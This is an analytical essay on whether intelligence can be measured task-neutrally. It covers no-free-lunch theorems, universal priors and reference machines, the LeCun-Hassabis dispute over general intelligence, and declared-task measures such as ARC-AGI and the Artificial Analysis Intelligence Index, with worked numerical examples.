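They don't support the Legg-Hutter weights nearly as well. An environment's weight depends on its total complexity, not on how much shorter its program is than its data. The reviews are highly compressible, but the compressed file still has more than three billion bits. An environment that presents reviews only has to give probabilities, not reproduce these particular reviews, but its program would presumably still have to contain a good deal of information about English. The compressibility of Amazon reviews also doesn't determine which of two environments with very short programs should count for more.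 If the switching game takes 30 bits and the repeating game 33, the first gets eight times the weight of the second.

An examiner could also use the data to give more weight to the kinds of structure that turn up most often. The data would support this weighting for our world, or more exactly for the parts of it that people have recorded and labelled, because that is where the data come from. They would give no reason to use the same weights for agents that face very different problems, and a task-neutral measure is supposed to cover those agents too.

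### Wolpert's rejoinder

In his 2020 essay, Wolpert replies that Lattimore and Hutter assume a particular prior, favouring hypotheses with short programs, and then show that algorithms perform differently under it. He says this is consistent with his theorems. Lattimore and Hutter accept that preferring simplicity is a bias towards certain problems, but they call it universal because it favours no style of structured problem over another. However, Hibbard's construction can make a chosen problem one of the simplest on a universal machine, so their claim requires some restriction on which machines are allowed.

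Wolpert makes a similar complaint about certain Bayesian arguments for Occam's razor, according to which a simpler family of hypotheses deserves more belief than a more complex one. He says one can use the same reasoning to make any algorithm superior to any other by redefining the families.

Wolpert also doubts that past success can justify an algorithm. Suppose that Professor Smith's search methods have usually beaten Professor Jones's. One forecaster expects Smith to keep winning, while another expects Jones to start winning. Without an assumption about which worlds are likely, Wolpert's theorem gives no reason to prefer the first forecaster. Nor does it give any reason to expect the next dataset to be compressible because earlier ones were.

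This is the problem of induction, and it applies equally to expecting bread to nourish us tomorrow. An examiner can reasonably set a test without solving it first. But an examiner who trusts past experience is relying on evidence about our world, and that is a reason to fit the weighting of tasks to our world rather than keep it neutral.

Wolpert also objects to guarantees like the bound that Goldblum and colleagues use. Proofs of such guarantees typically hold the true labelling fixed and average over possible training sets, although a learner is given its training set and not the true labelling. The guarantees also count errors on inputs that were in the training set. He argues that deriving a claim about unseen inputs from them, given the actual training set, requires an assumption about which labellings are likely.

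### Limits on computable learners

Solomonoff's method and the simplest-fit learner are both incomputable. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) asks what learners can achieve on infinite sequences of bits without a prior probability distribution over the sequences. Every computable predictor has what he calls an evil twin, which always predicts the opposite. The two never succeed on the same sequence, even if success means only that errors become vanishingly rare.

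Belot also argues that failure is "incomparably more common" than success, even among computable sequences. His standard for "more common" can be explained with a game in which two players take turns adding bits to a sequence. The second player wants a certain predictor to fail. On each turn, she runs the predictor and adds the opposite of each guess until the sequence has doubled in length. At least half of the predictions so far are then wrong. She can do this on every turn, so the error rate keeps returning to at least one half, whatever the first player does.

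This comparison can't rest on counting sequences, because each computable predictor succeeds on infinitely many computable sequences and fails on infinitely many, and the two infinities are the same size. Belot also notes that most of his results depend on a choice of topology, which determines which sequences lie close together. A supporter of universal weights could add that most of the failures may carry little weight. If a predictor's program is 10,000 bits long, a sequence built to defeat it can be generated by a program at most a constant number of bits longer, so the sequence's weight could be as small as about $2^{-10000}$. A computable predictor can therefore have a high weighted average even though it fails on infinitely many sequences.

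Some of these blind spots have nothing to do with long descriptions. A self-describing sequence begins with $k$ ones and a zero, and program number $k$ produces the whole sequence. The opening bits therefore identify a program for the sequence, yet no computable predictor learns all such sequences. A predictor can't just run program $k$, because it has to answer every time, and on other sequences that program may never print the next bit. Belot cites Lenore and Manuel Blum's remark that the sequences a computable predictor can learn are essentially those that a program can compute quickly. A learner that people can build therefore needs a bias about running time as well as description length.

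These limits don't apply to Solomonoff's method because it doesn't have to finish its calculations. Each prediction is a ratio of two numbers, and a program can approach both with estimates that increase towards them. The ratio of these estimates can rise or fall as they increase, so the program can never determine how close it is to the right answer.

### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think many of Wolpert's critics were wrong to accept the burden of proof. By replying that real problems follow a different distribution from Wolpert's, the critics took on the task of justifying that distribution, when they could have asked Wolpert to justify his. Wolpert seems to have in mind an objective physical chance of meeting each learning problem, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald see little reason to think such chances exist.

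They also deny that induction needs a general guarantee that the world is suited to it. They defend a local view of induction, in which a scientist brings specific assumptions to each problem. In machine learning, these assumptions are expressed as a model, which is the set of candidate hypotheses that the user supplies. The guarantees for methods such as cross-validation hold relative to that model.

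The choice of model has no similar justification. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) builds on this analysis and concludes that no model has an absolute justification, one that holds in every situation, because every set of hypotheses is a bad choice in some situations. The universal prior, including its reference machine, could be one such model. AIXI's top rank on its own machine would then be guaranteed only relative to that model. An examiner who wants a single score for all agents would still have no absolute reason to choose that machine.

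### How the two objections combine

A small example combines the no-free-lunch theorem with the reference-machine objection. Suppose three inputs each have a label of 0 or 1, and two learners see the first two labels and predict the third. One learner repeats the last label it saw, and the other predicts the opposite. Machine U has short programs for the labellings 000 and 111, so each of these gets a weight of 0.3, and the other six share the remaining 0.4 equally. Machine V runs U's programs but reverses the third label, so it favours 001 and 110 instead.

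| Weights | Error rate of "repeat" | Error rate of "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Machine U | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Machine V | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Average of U and V | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Equal weights produce a tie. Weighting by program length breaks the tie in opposite directions on the two machines. If the examiner averages the two machines equally, the tie returns. Most people would call 000 simpler than 001 and choose U, but the examiner needs a reason other than program length to prefer U, because V's programs for 001 are exactly as short as U's programs for 000. Müller's renaming argument against a natural machine uses the same symmetry.

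Lattimore and Hutter's stronger theorem partly answers this dilemma. Reversing "the third label" takes only a few bits because the unseen input has a fixed position. With a million inputs and a random training set of 10,000, a machine that reversed exactly the unseen labels would need a description of the training set, so its translator would take about 80,000 bits. A machine that reversed the labels of some easily described group of inputs could have a short translator. But if the group were large, the training set would almost certainly include some of its members, and the learner could notice the reversal. When random examples are plentiful, a learner that prefers simple labellings therefore does well on every machine with short translators to its own.

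Under the Legg-Hutter score, agents' experience arrives in a fixed order and depends on their own actions, so it isn't a random sample of this kind. A program can pick out "the next action" or "the first action" with very few bits, so a machine can swap the consequences of an agent's first action with almost no increase in program length. In the heaven-and-hell environment, where that action determines every later reward, the agent has no earlier experience from which to learn that the consequences are reversed.

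## Whether general intelligence means success at everything

Some researchers use the no-free-lunch theorems to attack more than a way of scoring agents. They argue that general intelligence doesn't exist, or that nobody could build it. Whether the theorems support this depends on what "general" means, and people use the word for at least three different abilities:

- Computational universality is the ability to compute, in principle, anything that any computer can compute.
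- Universal optimality is the ability to do at least as well as every other agent in every environment.
- Broad learning is the ability to learn a wide range of tasks with limited time, memory and data.

The table shows which of these abilities three very different systems have.

| System | Computational universality | Universal optimality | Broad learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming-language interpreter | Yes, given unlimited memory | No | No |
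| Lookup table | No | No | No |
| Human | Yes, given unlimited paper and time | No | Yes, over some range of tasks |

An interpreter is a program that carries out instructions written in a language such as Python. It can run any program, but it has no skill of its own. If we connect it to Legg and Hutter's alternating game without giving it a program, it earns no reward, even with a million times as much memory. Somebody could give it a program that alternates, but then the skill would come from the programmer.

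A lookup table lists a response for every possible input. A table of chess endgames can play those positions perfectly but is useless for anything else. A big enough table could imitate a learner for a while by listing a response to every possible history. But even if the agent observes only one bit per cycle, a table for 100 cycles needs about $10^{30}$ rows. The definition of broad learning therefore has to limit memory so that such a table doesn't count as a learner.

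A person with enough paper and patience can carry out any program by hand, and can also learn to cook, speak Finnish or repair a boiler. But people aren't the best at everything, since chess programs beat every human player.

No agent is universally optimal. The heaven-and-hell environment and its mirror image reward opposite first actions, so no agent can do best in both. The no-free-lunch theorems also rule out universal optimality under their conditions, where all agents have the same average performance. An agent that was never worse than its rivals and sometimes better would have a higher average.

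The no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out a learner that succeeds at a broad range of tasks. Nearly all the tasks they cover have no pattern to learn, and a learner can fail at all of those and still master thousands of others.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum essay from 2014, calls the theorems uninteresting for a slightly different reason, which is that we only need an agent to perform well in most environments, not all. This argument works only if "most" refers to a weighting that doesn't count every task equally, such as one that favours the tasks people care about. If every task counts equally, no learner does well on most of them. Suppose a learner has to give yes-or-no answers for 100 inputs it hasn't seen, and we count every possible labelling once. Whatever it has learned, it gets 60 or more answers right on fewer than 3 percent of the labellings.

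### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, had called the concept "complete BS" on a podcast. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he objected to people using the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, where choosing a good move means exploring a tree of possible continuations, which people don't have the memory to do. If there were 30 possible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead would produce 810,000 sequences.

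LeCun had made this complaint before. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* describes a talk in which he said he hated the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence". He did think machines could reach human-level intelligence.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around the "target distribution" it is learning, meaning the mix of problems it is likely to meet. But he said a general system's architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called human brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, such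 as chatbots) "approximate Turing Machines". On the chess example, he said that Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, may not play perfectly, but that it was amazing that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

Hassabis's step from Turing machines to learning doesn't work as it stands, because a program interpreter is as close to a Turing machine as a brain is, and it learns nothing. One could read Hassabis as claiming only that for each computable task there is some program that performs it, and that a brain or a model could run that program. Apart from the limits of memory, this is true, but it is equally true of the interpreter. The stronger reading is that a single learner could learn every computable task given enough time, memory and data. Putnam's construction refutes this for sequence prediction, because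 for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that it never learns to predict, however much data it gets.

The invention of chess is better evidence, because it bears on broad learning. Wei Dai makes a similar point in the discussion below *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. Humans can specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, before evolution has produced a specialised intelligence for any of them. This would be hard to explain if broad learning were a poor route to specialised skill. The essay's author was not convinced that evolution is a good guide here, and added that humans needed a long time and the knowledge of earlier generations to become so capable. Some of the achievement therefore belongs to societies rather than individual brains, though people still had to be able to learn what earlier generations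 had left them.

Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do, a definition that has little to do with Turing machines. Both that definition and his concession about the target distribution concern a particular range of tasks. He and LeCun both accept that a finite mind is better suited to some problems than to others, but they disagree about whether such a mind deserves to be called general.

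### Counting the possible tasks

Two months later, LeCun answered the Turing-machine argument with one about efficiency, in a paper with three colleagues, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that human brains are approximately Turing-complete, but say that it wouldn't matter if they were, because people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They say people feel general because they can't see what they are missing.

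LeCun gave a more detailed version in an earlier interview, the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. He imagined the million fibres of one optic nerve as on-off switches and asked how many yes-or-no functions of those switches there are. He answered $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, but that is the number of possible input patterns. A function can assign yes or no to each pattern, so there are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ functions, which makes his argument stronger.

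The argument is easier to follow with 50 switches. They have

$$2^{50}\approx1.1\times10^{15}$$

possible settings. An arbitrary yes-or-no function can give either answer for each setting, and no answer helps to work out another, so specifying the function takes $2^{50}$ bits, or about 141 terabytes. A learner would have to see every setting to know the whole function. At one per second, that would take about 36 million years.

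A system with a trillion bits of memory has at most $2^{10^{12}}$ memory states, so it can represent at most that many of the $2^{2^{50}}$ functions. Even to get at least 60 percent of the answers right on every function, a system would need about 33 trillion bits.

The calculation is sound, but it applies to any physical system, including any computer we could build, so it can't show that humans are specialised in a way that some other finite mind would not be. It also gives every function the same weight, as the no-free-lunch theorems do, and almost all of these functions are indistinguishable from lists of coin tosses, which can be memorised but have no pattern to learn. A library that held every book ever written would contain a tiny share of the possible strings of letters, but a reader would hardly call its collection narrow for that reason.

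A forum commenter raised the same difficulty in 2014 in reply to *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, which had argued that humans are far from general because they would be hopeless at predicting a randomly chosen complicated Turing machine and would probably score very low on the scale behind AIXI. The commenter said that nothing with limited computing power can predict random Turing machines. The guess about the score is also doubtful, because a Legg-Hutter score depends heavily on simple environments, and difficulty with complicated environments doesn't show how people would do in simple ones.

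LeCun's other example from the interview is stronger. In it, a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and inserts a device that permanently shuffles the nerve's million fibres. All the visual information still arrives, but signals from neighbouring points in the world end up far apart in the brain. Neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours, so LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

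This task has a lot of structure. Specifying the shuffle takes about 18.5 million bits, whereas an arbitrary function of the same inputs would take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ bits. A learner that assumed nothing about which inputs were neighbours would learn shuffled images as easily as ordinary ones. LeCun bases his claim about the child on anatomy, not on an experiment. If he is right, human vision depends on an inductive bias that fits the ordinary world but fails on a learnable task just outside it.

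But the example concerns one part of the brain, and a person can approach the problem in other ways. Neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness, so fibres that tend to be active together probably started out side by side. A programmer could use this to write software that puts the image back in order. The programmer's visual cortex would be as specialised as before, but broad learning can include building a tool for a task that one's senses can't handle.

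### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up AGI as a goal. They say a useful definition of AGI must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and they reject seven well-known definitions for failing at least one of these tests. They reject Legg and Hutter's as infeasible because no finite system can have strong ability in all computable environments. They reject Hassabis's as inconsistent because it is presented as general but covers only cognitive tasks that humans can do. They list OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", twice, rejecting it once as inconsistent because it covers only some tasks and once as impossible to assess because the set of tasks keeps growing.

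Almost no definition of AGI can pass both the feasibility and consistency tests. A definition that covers every task fails the feasibility test, and one that covers fewer fails the consistency test because it isn't general. This argument works only if "general" has to mean "covering everything", which is not how people normally use the word. A general store, for example, sells many kinds of goods but not every kind.

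Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that they are arguing about a word. They reply that words matter when they name the goal of an entire field, and that believing humans to be general has led researchers to aim too low, at imitating people. This is a reason to find a better word, but it isn't evidence against broad learning. A contributor to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, an online discussion of LeCun's earlier statements, notes that he expects machines to eventually surpass humans in every domain where humans are intelligent, which most people would call AGI. Still, the word does cause confusion. Erika Johnson reports on four UC San Diego scholars who argue that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards, while Hassabis said in 2026 that AGI was possible within the next five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills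 of the singularity*.

Goldfeder and colleagues base their mathematical argument against complete generality on the no-free-lunch theorems, which they take to mean that no single algorithm works best on every problem. That is fair, but Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't require an agent to be best, or even good, in every environment. It measures an agent's weighted average performance across environments, and such a scale can be useful even if no agent reaches the top. Goldfeder and colleagues also object that the definition emphasises ability over adaptability. But the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it has to learn in order to do well.

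They then put the theorem "differently", saying that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the energy for each task approaches zero. This is a separate argument, because the theorems compare algorithms without counting energy or computing time. The argument also assumes that each task needs its own share of energy, but one short procedure can solve infinitely many problems, such as the method children learn at school for adding numbers. If tasks have nothing in common, limited energy does force a choice between them, but how much real tasks have in common is an empirical question.

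Goldfeder and colleagues cite negative transfer, in which training one network on several tasks makes it worse at each because the tasks compete for the same capacity. Training on several tasks together can help when they share an underlying structure. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made large gains by concentrating on that one problem. They expect that a system that had to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would do worse at each task than a specialist.

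They add that the combined system could match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each job to the right one, as some large language models do internally. The simplest version is a box containing two specialists and a switch that detects whether a job involves proteins or laundry. The box would do both jobs as well as the specialists, using roughly the resources of the two combined. If total resources were fixed, a single specialist could still devote more of them to its own task. So the argument supports specialised components, and sometimes specialised systems, but it doesn't show that one system can't cover a wide range of tasks.

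*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* offers a small model in which breadth doesn't pay. It gives an agent three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and defines its power as the product of the three. Suppose the following agents take equal effort to build:

| Abilities | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

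The most specialised agent is the most powerful, even though multiplying the abilities penalises weakness in any of them. In another of the essay's examples, joining two specialists, (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5), yields only (21, 21, 5). The pair has a power of 2,205, less than the 2,500 each specialist had alone. These numbers are invented, and if the same effort could produce (20, 20, 20), the generalist would be more powerful, at 8,000. The value of breadth therefore depends on how much effort it takes to build, which a no-free-lunch theorem can't determine.

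Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument, about computing resources, from the theory of planning. A problem involving 50 facts that can each be true or false can have $2^{50}$ possible states, and several standard kinds of planning problem are intractable in the worst case. A planner that must handle all of them can't be relied on to be fast, while one that handles only a restricted kind can use the regularities of that kind to avoid most of the search. Because this argument takes resources into account, it does show a limit on broad learning. But the limit concerns the hardest problems, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that planning often works in practice.

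### Whether adaptability avoids a choice of tasks

In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. This is a demanding form of broad learning. It resembles a suggestion in the discussion of the 2014 essay that the closest thing to general intelligence might be a "skill acquisition module", which would produce specialised modules for particular fields.

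The proposal still requires a choice of tasks. Its human part covers the tasks humans can do. Beyond those, it counts only tasks that have "utility", a condition meant to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless ones. Goldfeder and colleagues say they haven't defined utility precisely. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible definitions and consider the choice between them largely irrelevant to their argument.

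It may be irrelevant to their criticism of AGI, but it matters for measuring SAI. Suppose two systems need different amounts of time to learn a new language and to solve a new kind of protein problem:

| | Language | Protein problem | Average, equal weights | Average, language counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| System B | 6 hours | 3 hours | 4.5 hours | 5.25 hours |

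System B adapts faster if the tasks count equally, and System A does if language counts three times as much. Someone who ranks tasks by economic value could easily choose different weights from someone who asks the public.

Speed also depends on what a system already knows. One that has practised nearly the same protein problem will seem to adapt in minutes, and a lookup table that contains the answers needs no time to adapt. An examiner would have to decide which tasks count as new for each system. François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider the closest to their own, takes prior knowledge and experience into account, but their metric includes only speed.

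Their criticism of other definitions also applies to this one. They object that a definition based on performance requires an ever-growing list of benchmarks, and that testing skills one by one is hopeless because the space of possible skills is effectively unbounded. But measuring how fast a system learns requires giving it something to learn, so an examiner still has to sample tasks from that space. The requirement to exceed humans at any task they can do also can't strictly be met, because many people already play noughts and crosses perfectly.

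The choice of tasks would matter less if one system learned faster than another on every task anyone proposed to count, because the faster learner would rank higher whether the examiner measured utility by economic value or by public agreement. But if Goldfeder and colleagues are right that specialised systems outperform general ones, this should rarely happen among the best systems, since each specialist will be fastest on its own tasks.

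## Measures that state which tasks they count

Goldfeder and colleagues needed a list of useful tasks before they could measure how fast a system adapts. An examiner can choose a range of tasks, publish the tasks and their weights, and make claims only about that range. The score is not task-neutral, but people who dislike the weights can change them and recalculate.

### Environments that resemble the physical world

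After building the chess machine and proving the tie between agents, Hibbard ended the same paper by proposing a measure that states which tasks it counts. To avoid both results, he looked for a weighting that still uses program length but is less abstract than Kolmogorov complexity.

In Hibbard's revised model, an environment is a program in an ordinary programming language. The program reserves a fixed amount of memory at the start and can't call itself, so it has only finitely many states. Hibbard doesn't regard this as a serious loss, because the universe may be finite too. He cites an estimate by Seth Lloyd that the universe contains no more than $10^{90}$ bits of information.

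Programs also have a minimum and a maximum length. The maximum makes the list of environments finite, so the weights no longer have to shrink as environments get more complex, and harder environments can even count for more. Hibbard sees some reason to count them more. Solomonoff's method prefers short programs because it uses them as answers that explain the data, but an intelligence test uses programs as questions, and longer ones are harder. He also says that short programs are more likely to turn up by chance, and an examiner may want to weight environments by how probable they are.

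The actions and observations are numbers. Short programs that combine arithmetic with if-then rules generally respond gradually to changes in the agent's actions, apart from occasional jumps. Suppose an agent controlling a heater has seen a setting of 4 produce 18 degrees and a setting of 5 produce 20. It can guess that 4.5 will produce about 19. Such a guess would be worthless in the environments behind Hibbard's tie.

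Built-in arithmetic favours environments like ours, as Hibbard intends. He argues that our idea of intelligence comes from using our minds in the physical world, and that a measure's usefulness depends mainly on how its weighting "abstracts from our world".

Hibbard only sketches the model and doesn't name a language, set the length limits or fix the weights. He wants the score to depend on many environments instead of one, but a minimum program length may not guarantee this. Suppose the language ignores everything after an "end" instruction, and the examiner gives equal weight to all programs of 1,000 bits. An environment that needs only 20 bits, including the "end", then gets about a millionth of the total weight, because about one in a million of the programs begins with those 20 bits. A universal prior would give it about the same weight. If a single bit were enough to specify chess,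 chess would again have half of the total. The examiner could prevent this by counting each environment only once or by choosing a language without such shortcuts, but either choice would have to be part of the declaration.

### Stated distributions of goals and environments

Hibbard proposed one particular range of environments. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the range a variable that every claim about intelligence has to specify. Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, wanted to avoid both "excessive mathematical generality" and "excessive anthropomorphism", and defined general intelligence relative to an assumed measure of how simple goals and environments are. His *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) defines "pragmatic general intelligence" as the capability to achieve goals in environments, relative to prior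 distributions over both. In notation like Legg and Hutter's, a measure of this kind has the form

$$\Pi(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}\sum_{g}\nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g\mid\mu)\,V_{\mu,g}^{\pi},$$

where $\nu(\mu)$ is the probability of the environment, $\gamma(g\mid\mu)$ is the probability of the goal $g$ in that environment, and $V_{\mu,g}^{\pi}$ is how well the agent achieves it.

Legg and Hutter put the goal inside the environment by means of the reward. Separating the two makes the examiner's choices easier to see. Suppose a robot spends 80 percent of its time in a home and 20 percent in a workshop. It achieves 0.4 at cooking, 0.8 at cleaning and 0.9 at repairs. If the household wants cooking and cleaning equally often, and the workshop wants only repairs, the robot scores

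$$0.8\times(0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.8)+0.2\times0.9=0.66 .$$

In a household that never cooks, it scores 0.82. Neither the robot nor the rooms have changed.

Goertzel also proposes an "efficient" version, which adjusts the score for the computing resources the agent uses. This can reverse a ranking. An agent that achieves 0.6 in three hours scores 0.2 per hour, which puts it behind one that achieves 0.5 in one hour. But under plain division, an agent that achieves 0.01 in a hundredth of an hour scores 1 per hour and would beat both. An examiner who cares about efficiency therefore has to decide how much performance an hour is worth, and whether to count hours, memory or electricity.

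A third measure, the "degree of generality", is meant to separate general from narrow systems. An agent that is moderately good at every task on the list can have the same average score as one that is excellent at half of them, and a measure of breadth could distinguish the two. But breadth depends on which tasks count as different, and ten kinds of chess puzzle might count as ten tasks or as one.

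The formula can't produce a ranking until someone supplies the distributions, so it doesn't tell an examiner which tasks to choose. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, argue that any real intelligence with limited resources will combine general principles, such as Solomonoff induction, with structures that reflect the tasks and environments it was created for. If they are right, a test that draws on one system's intended tasks and environments will usually favour that system, and the declaration should make this visible.

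### Chollet's human scope

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, argued in 2019 that generality always has a scope, and that the human scope is the meaningful one. The no-free-lunch theorems support the first claim, at least for learners. According to *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025), the more regularities a designer assumes, the fewer problems an algorithm covers and the more efficient it is on those problems. Each added assumption also increases the risk that the algorithm ends up in a world where the assumptions are false.

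The no-free-lunch theorems give no reason to prefer the human range of tasks to a bat's, so that preference has to come from the measure's purpose.

Chollet also distinguishes skills from intelligence. Pfister and Jud explain that a skill is a solution to a particular kind of problem, and intelligence is the ability to create new skills. An examiner who accepts this distinction can't simply publish a list of tasks, because subjects would practise them. The examiner has to state the range from which new tasks will come and what subjects may know beforehand.

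ARC-AGI was an attempt at a measure that states which tasks it counts. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, in which a hidden rule, such as "mirror it horizontally", turns the first grid into the second. The subject has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. All the rules are supposed to use only "core knowledge", meaning basic human beliefs such as the existence of objects and simple arithmetic and geometry.

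Pfister and Jud find Chollet's list incomplete. Several tasks use the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, which aren't on it. It is also unclear whether the list covers concepts derived from its entries, such as multiplication from addition, and then division and prime numbers.

Their more serious objection is to the form of the tasks. A subject can check a possible rule against the examples before answering, so a program with enough computing power can try combinations of known operations until one fits. For most problems in the physical world, nobody can test the solution in advance. They think OpenAI's o3 model worked by this kind of search when it scored 87.5 percent in 2024, at an estimated computing cost of $346,000. Even if they are wrong about o3, the objection applies to the benchmark. A declaration can describe the content of the tasks accurately and still leave out a feature that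 most of them share.

Pfister and Jud's own definition doesn't avoid favouring some tasks. They call an agent more intelligent the more efficiently it can achieve more diverse goals in more diverse worlds with less knowledge. They leave open how to measure diversity and how to weigh it against efficiency. Any measure of diversity would determine which worlds count as different, and so how much weight each kind of world gets.

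### For and against human tasks

A practical reason to count human tasks is that people can take the same test. A score of 60 means little by itself, but more if we know that experienced accountants score 55. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, scaled one of its tests of professional work so that human experts had a rating of 1,000. The comparison depends on the quality of the judges, which in this case were other language models.

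Results on human tasks also have consequences that people care about. An employer wants to know whether a system can prepare a tax return, not how it would perform in an environment generated by a random program. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, said in 2005 that human-level AI would mean being able to automate most of the tasks people do for pay. And people can often recognise a good answer to a human problem, whereas many of Legg and Veness's longer random environments were incomprehensible.

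The most obvious drawback of a list of tasks humans can do is that it gives no credit for abilities humans lack. An examiner can reduce this problem by listing tasks that matter to people, whether or not people can do them, such as predicting the shape of a protein. But this only works for abilities that someone has already thought of a use for. The Legg-Hutter score would also barely reflect a strange ability if only complex environments reward it.

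Human tasks also depend on culture and period. An examiner in 1900 might have given a lot of weight to mental arithmetic and handwriting. Nilsson's list may also shrink to the jobs that machines do badly, because few people are paid to do a job once machines do it. Dating the measure helps. Statisticians who compile a price index also have to deal with change, because households keep buying different goods. They can price the old and new baskets for the same year and use the overlap to link the two series. An examiner could similarly link the old and new task lists by testing the same agents on both. This wouldn't settle a disagreement between two cultures today, but the examiner can calculate the score with each culture's weights and see whether the ranking changes.

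Another objection is that such a measure covers only some tasks, so it shouldn't be called general. LeCun and Hassabis disagreed partly about the word "general". An examiner can avoid the dispute by naming the range of tasks, for instance "office work in English" instead of "intelligence". In practice, people tend to use the shorter name. Artificial Analysis calls its main index the Intelligence Index, though it describes the index as mainly text-based and in English.

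### How much the weights matter

Once the tasks are on the table, anyone can check how far a ranking depends on their weights. Take the two agents from the discussion of reference machines. Agent 1 scores 0.9 and 0.2 on two tasks, and agent 2 scores 0.3 and 0.8. If the first task has a share $w$ of the weight, agent 1 leads when

$$0.9w+0.2(1-w)>0.3w+0.8(1-w),$$

which simplifies to $w>\tfrac12$.

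| Weight of the first task | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.375 | 0.675 |
| 50% | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 75% | 0.725 | 0.425 |

If agent 1 is ahead by $a$ on the first task and behind by $b$ on the second, it leads overall when the first task's weight $w$ is greater than $b/(a+b)$. With $a=0.6$ and $b=0.2$, it leads when the first task gets more than a quarter of the weight. An examiner who publishes this threshold narrows the argument about intelligence to whether the first task deserves that much weight.

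With more tasks, one agent's overall lead over another is the weighted average of its leads on the individual tasks, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. An agent that is better on every task therefore leads under any weighting, which is the dominance described earlier.

Reporting the range of the lead is better than reporting the range of each agent's score. Suppose agent 3 scores 0.95 and 0.25 where agent 1 scores 0.9 and 0.2. Agent 3 leads by 0.05 whatever the weights are, but the ranges of the two agents' weighted scores, 0.25 to 0.95 and 0.2 to 0.9, overlap almost completely, which makes the comparison look uncertain.

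One way to compare agents is to agree on limits for each task's weight, such as between 5 and 30 percent, and check whether the agents' order ever changes within them. This is safer than reporting that an agent leads under, say, 70 percent of all weightings, because that percentage depends on how weightings are counted, which is the same kind of choice as how to weight tasks.

None of this tests the list of tasks itself. Equal weights produce a tie between agents 1 and 2. If the examiner splits the first task into two very similar ones and again weights everything equally, agent 1 wins by 0.67 to 0.47. The units can also change how much a test counts without changing its stated weight. Artificial Analysis scores one of its tests with an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons. To include the rating in its index, it subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a lead of 100 Elo points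 becomes 5 points out of 100. If it divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would count twice as much, although the published weight would still be 15 percent.

### The Intelligence Index in September 2026

Artificial Analysis publishes the tests in its index, their weights and a history of changes, so readers can check how the index has changed. On 1 September 2026 it was using version 4.1.1. Three days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2, which dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that had become too easy for the leading models. It added AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, and GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about long documents. The weight of general tasks rose from 18 to 30 percent, while agentic work, coding and science each lost 4 percentage points. Version 4.3, released within days, kept these weights but replaced a simulated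 banking test with AutomationBench-AA, a broader test of business software. It also moved to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, in which models complete tasks by typing commands.

The table compares five models at their highest settings. The version 4.1.1 scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and, for Meta's model, from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). The version 4.3 scores come from its announcement of that version.

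| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |

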